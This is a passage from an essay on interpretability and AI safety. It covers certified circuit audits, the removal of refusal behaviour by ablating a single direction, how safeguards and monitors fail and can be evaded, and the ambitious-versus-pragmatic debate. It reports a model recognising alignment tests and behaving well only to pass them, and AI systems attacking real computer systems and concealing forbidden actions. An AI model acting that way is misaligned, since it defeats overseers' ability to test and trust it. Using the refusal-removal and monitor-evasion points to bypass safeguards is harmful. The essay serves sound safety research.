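2. **Pilot:** estimate how often each set succeeds.
3. **Register:** record a claim, such as "at most three heads are enough at a threshold of 0.90", and predict how many trials it will take to establish.
4. **Certify:** run real interventions on newly drawn pairs of prompts until the evidence is strong enough to support the claim.

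The stopping rule limits the chance of certifying a false claim to 5%. Of the 223 claims audited, 220 were certified, each after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The other three were not certified, but that does not show that they are false. Every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a separate sample of prompts. For 89% of the claims, the number of interventions fell within the range predicted beforehand, which was designed to contain 80%.

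He and colleagues also tested 118 claims that no smaller set was enough, and certified all of them. Ruling out each head in a model individually took only about 1,000 interventions, far fewer than ruling out every pair. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together established the exact circuit size.

These results are strong within their scope. The certificates show that particular heads can redirect particular answers on prompts of a given type. They do not show what algorithm the heads carry out or how the model behaves on other prompts, and they guarantee nothing about other components. The researchers could prove that no smaller set was enough because they had a complete list of candidates and a test for each.

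A claim such as "this model has no mechanism for deception" is hard to verify because the mechanism could use any combination of heads, neurons or directions, and it might act only in situations that nobody has tested. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting exactly what a search covered. For instance, a report could state that researchers found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest scores, instead of claiming that none exists.

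We can roughly estimate the value of a failed search. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism, that the mechanism, if present, is equally likely to be in any part of the network, and that researchers would recognise it if they examined the part containing it.

| Share of the network examined | Remaining chance of a harmful mechanism |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
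| 90% | 1.1% |

A failed search therefore provides some reassurance, but little if it covered only 30% of the network. These figures also overstate the reassurance. Researchers usually examine the parts that seem most relevant, and a mechanism spread across many parts may look harmless in each of them. The mechanism may also have backups. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who report removing a deceptive circuit, after which another pathway takes over.

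More behavioural testing can't always make up for an incomplete account of the mechanism. He and colleagues built two small networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one in which the signal follows a single chain. After two updates, both give identical outputs for every input, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

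Partial access to a network's internals may still not be enough to identify its mechanism. In a related experiment, the researchers left one unit unrecorded and found that different mechanisms could produce the same data, so more of the same recordings would not tell them apart. With several hidden units, setting one of them directly distinguished networks that recordings alone could not. A developer who wants reassurance therefore needs to consider which parts of the network the tests reach, as well as how many tests there are.

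### A certified safeguard that one change can remove

He and colleagues used the same kind of audit on refusal. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests as a safety measure, and earlier research suggested that these refusals depend on a single direction in the residual stream, meaning one pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker.

The audit tested whether removing some direction would stop a model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. This claim needs only one successful direction. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, the researchers certified the claim with 120 to 200 live requests. They then tried the certified direction on 572 harmful requests. The models had refused 65% to 91% of such requests, but with the direction removed they refused at most 1.4%.

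Adding a direction had the reverse effect, making the models refuse between 94.5% and 99.8% of harmless requests. So a single direction in each model can largely determine whether the model refuses.

This finding is well supported, but the account it gives is partial. It doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request, which components produce the direction, or how later layers turn it into a refusal. The researchers also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase among its first 12 tokens. By that measure, a model without the direction might count as answering even if it failed to give dangerous information.

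Those details are hardly needed to use the result as a warning. Anyone who can edit a model's activity or weights could remove nearly all its refusals with one change, so a high refusal rate provides little protection once the weights are public. The missing details matter much more when the result is used to reassure. A developer would need to know what makes the direction active to predict whether a model will refuse an unusual or disguised request, and the audit doesn't explain this.

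Barez and colleagues point out that knowing how a model refuses dangerous requests can also help attackers, who may be able to write requests that don't trigger the mechanism. They recommend testing safeguards against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work.

### What does a safeguard that works 90% of the time guarantee?

A safeguard that stops 90% of harmful requests in a test will stop about 90% of similar requests in use. It isn't guaranteed to stop any particular request, and the consequences of a 90% success rate can vary greatly depending on why the other 10% of requests get through.

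If a safeguard that blocks 90% of test requests fails at random, an attacker can repeat the same request until it gets through. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, in ten attempts and 99% in 44. If the safeguard always fails on the same 10% of requests, repeating a blocked request never works, but an attacker who finds one that gets through can use it every time and share it with others. In that case, the 90% block rate describes the test requests better than it describes the risk from a determined attacker.

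The requests used in testing may also differ from those the model receives in use. Barez and colleagues describe safeguards that reduce toxic language in standard tests but could miss new slang or other languages. Many such failures produce no error message. For example, a developer who adds a direction to make a model more honest gets no alert if the direction stops working on some inputs.

Adding a second safeguard helps if it fails on different inputs from the first. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of harmful requests would together let through 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they failed on exactly the same requests. Two monitors that read the same internal feature could easily fail on the same requests. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend several independent safeguards of different kinds, including some that monitor behaviour.

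A monitor's task is easier if it only needs to catch a harmful project once. If a project involves three suspicious actions and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all three is 0.1^3, or 0.1%, assuming the failures are independent.

The distinction matters for a common defence of partial understanding. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in July 2025, summarised Nanda's position as being that interpretability could help a great deal by picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time. Taken literally, this gives an 81% chance of detecting any one use of a randomly chosen concept. Repeated use would raise the chance for the concepts a monitor can detect, but the other 10% would stay invisible however often the model used them:

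| Times the model uses the concept | Chance of detecting it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 or more | About 90% |

This would still be far better than no monitor. The summary adds the condition that other techniques must fill the gaps. But if a model's harmful behaviour depends on one of the concepts the monitor can't detect, a long record without alarms provides no reassurance.

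### Full understanding or useful partial understanding?

These limits on reassurance are part of a wider dispute about the goal of interpretability research. Ambitious interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer networks completely, while pragmatic interpretability is the use of whatever partial understanding helps with a particular safety problem.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, defends the first approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Gao's arguments compares interpretability with debugging software. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, but a debugger shows the program's internal state and may reveal that several of the guesses rested on false assumptions. Full understanding would have the same advantage where different explanations predict the same outward behaviour,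 for example when a model might be scheming.

Gao also argues that a method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works now. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings at random will not know when the fix will fail, and researchers will have the same problem with a safeguard whose mechanism nobody understands.

The evidence that full understanding is achievable comes mostly from small models. The Mary and John circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,600 channels in total. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have trained new models to have simpler circuits, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. These circuits also pass a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over the model's whole training data, not just over examples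 of the task. But a model built to be simple is easier to explain than one that was not, as Leo Gao acknowledges. He also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise.

One commenter on the essay questions whether the goal makes sense. A model absorbs so much detail about the world that no person could hold a full understanding of it in mind. Answering even a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. Researchers could settle for strong arguments, but backup components and components that work against the right answer make even those difficult. The commenter adds that settling for strong arguments would leave little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one.

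Another commenter gives a better reason to keep the ambitious approach. If developers use a partial signal to train or select models, they may favour models in which the signal is hidden. A monitor for deceptive thoughts might report fewer of them because the thoughts have changed form. This risk seriously weakens any safety argument that depends on one partly understood feature, especially if the developer has also used that feature in training. A deeper understanding could help developers correct the cause and might be harder to evade.

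*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved to the pragmatic approach. The team was disappointed by progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own. It found that most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and complex tasks. It now chooses a proxy task, meaning a measurable problem whose solution would show progress towards safety, and tries the simplest methods first.

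The team's main example shows what partial understanding can achieve. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction linked to awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

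Even without a complete circuit, the experiment showed that the original test's 0% was misleading. The 8% is much less useful as reassurance, because it doesn't establish how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate might have been higher if that awareness had been fully removed. Subtracting the direction may also have changed other aspects of the model's behaviour.

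Proxy tasks can also show that a partial account is less useful than it looks. Google DeepMind worked for much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into features. The methods improved on technical measures, such as how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The team had expected classifiers built from a few of these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this expectation was mostly wrong.

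Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly out of concern that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, and partly because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out soon after each incident why the model acted as it did.

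Partial evidence is better suited to an investigation of this kind than to a general safety claim. Researchers are looking for a cause of one harmful act that has already happened, and they can test each proposed cause by intervening. They don't have to show that the model contains no other problem.

Not everyone has made this shift. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour and use them to detect and correct misalignment, and calls it an ambitious bet. In October 2026, Cammarata's argument that neurons are mostly understandable gave new hope to supporters of full understanding. *Newsroom America* (2026) reported that Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

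The pragmatic position is reasonable for many everyday uses of AI. Barez and colleagues argue that developers should generally be able to release systems that meet carefully defined practical standards, without explaining everything inside them. Waiting for a complete explanation could delay useful applications and take money from safeguards that already work. But they make an exception for high-stakes uses, where a single failure could be disastrous. A safety argument for these uses may need to show that a harmful mechanism is absent. In the 2025 interview *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model's complexities to guarantee that. If he is right, developers will have to limit what these systems can do, because no partial account of their mechanisms could show that they are safe without those limits.
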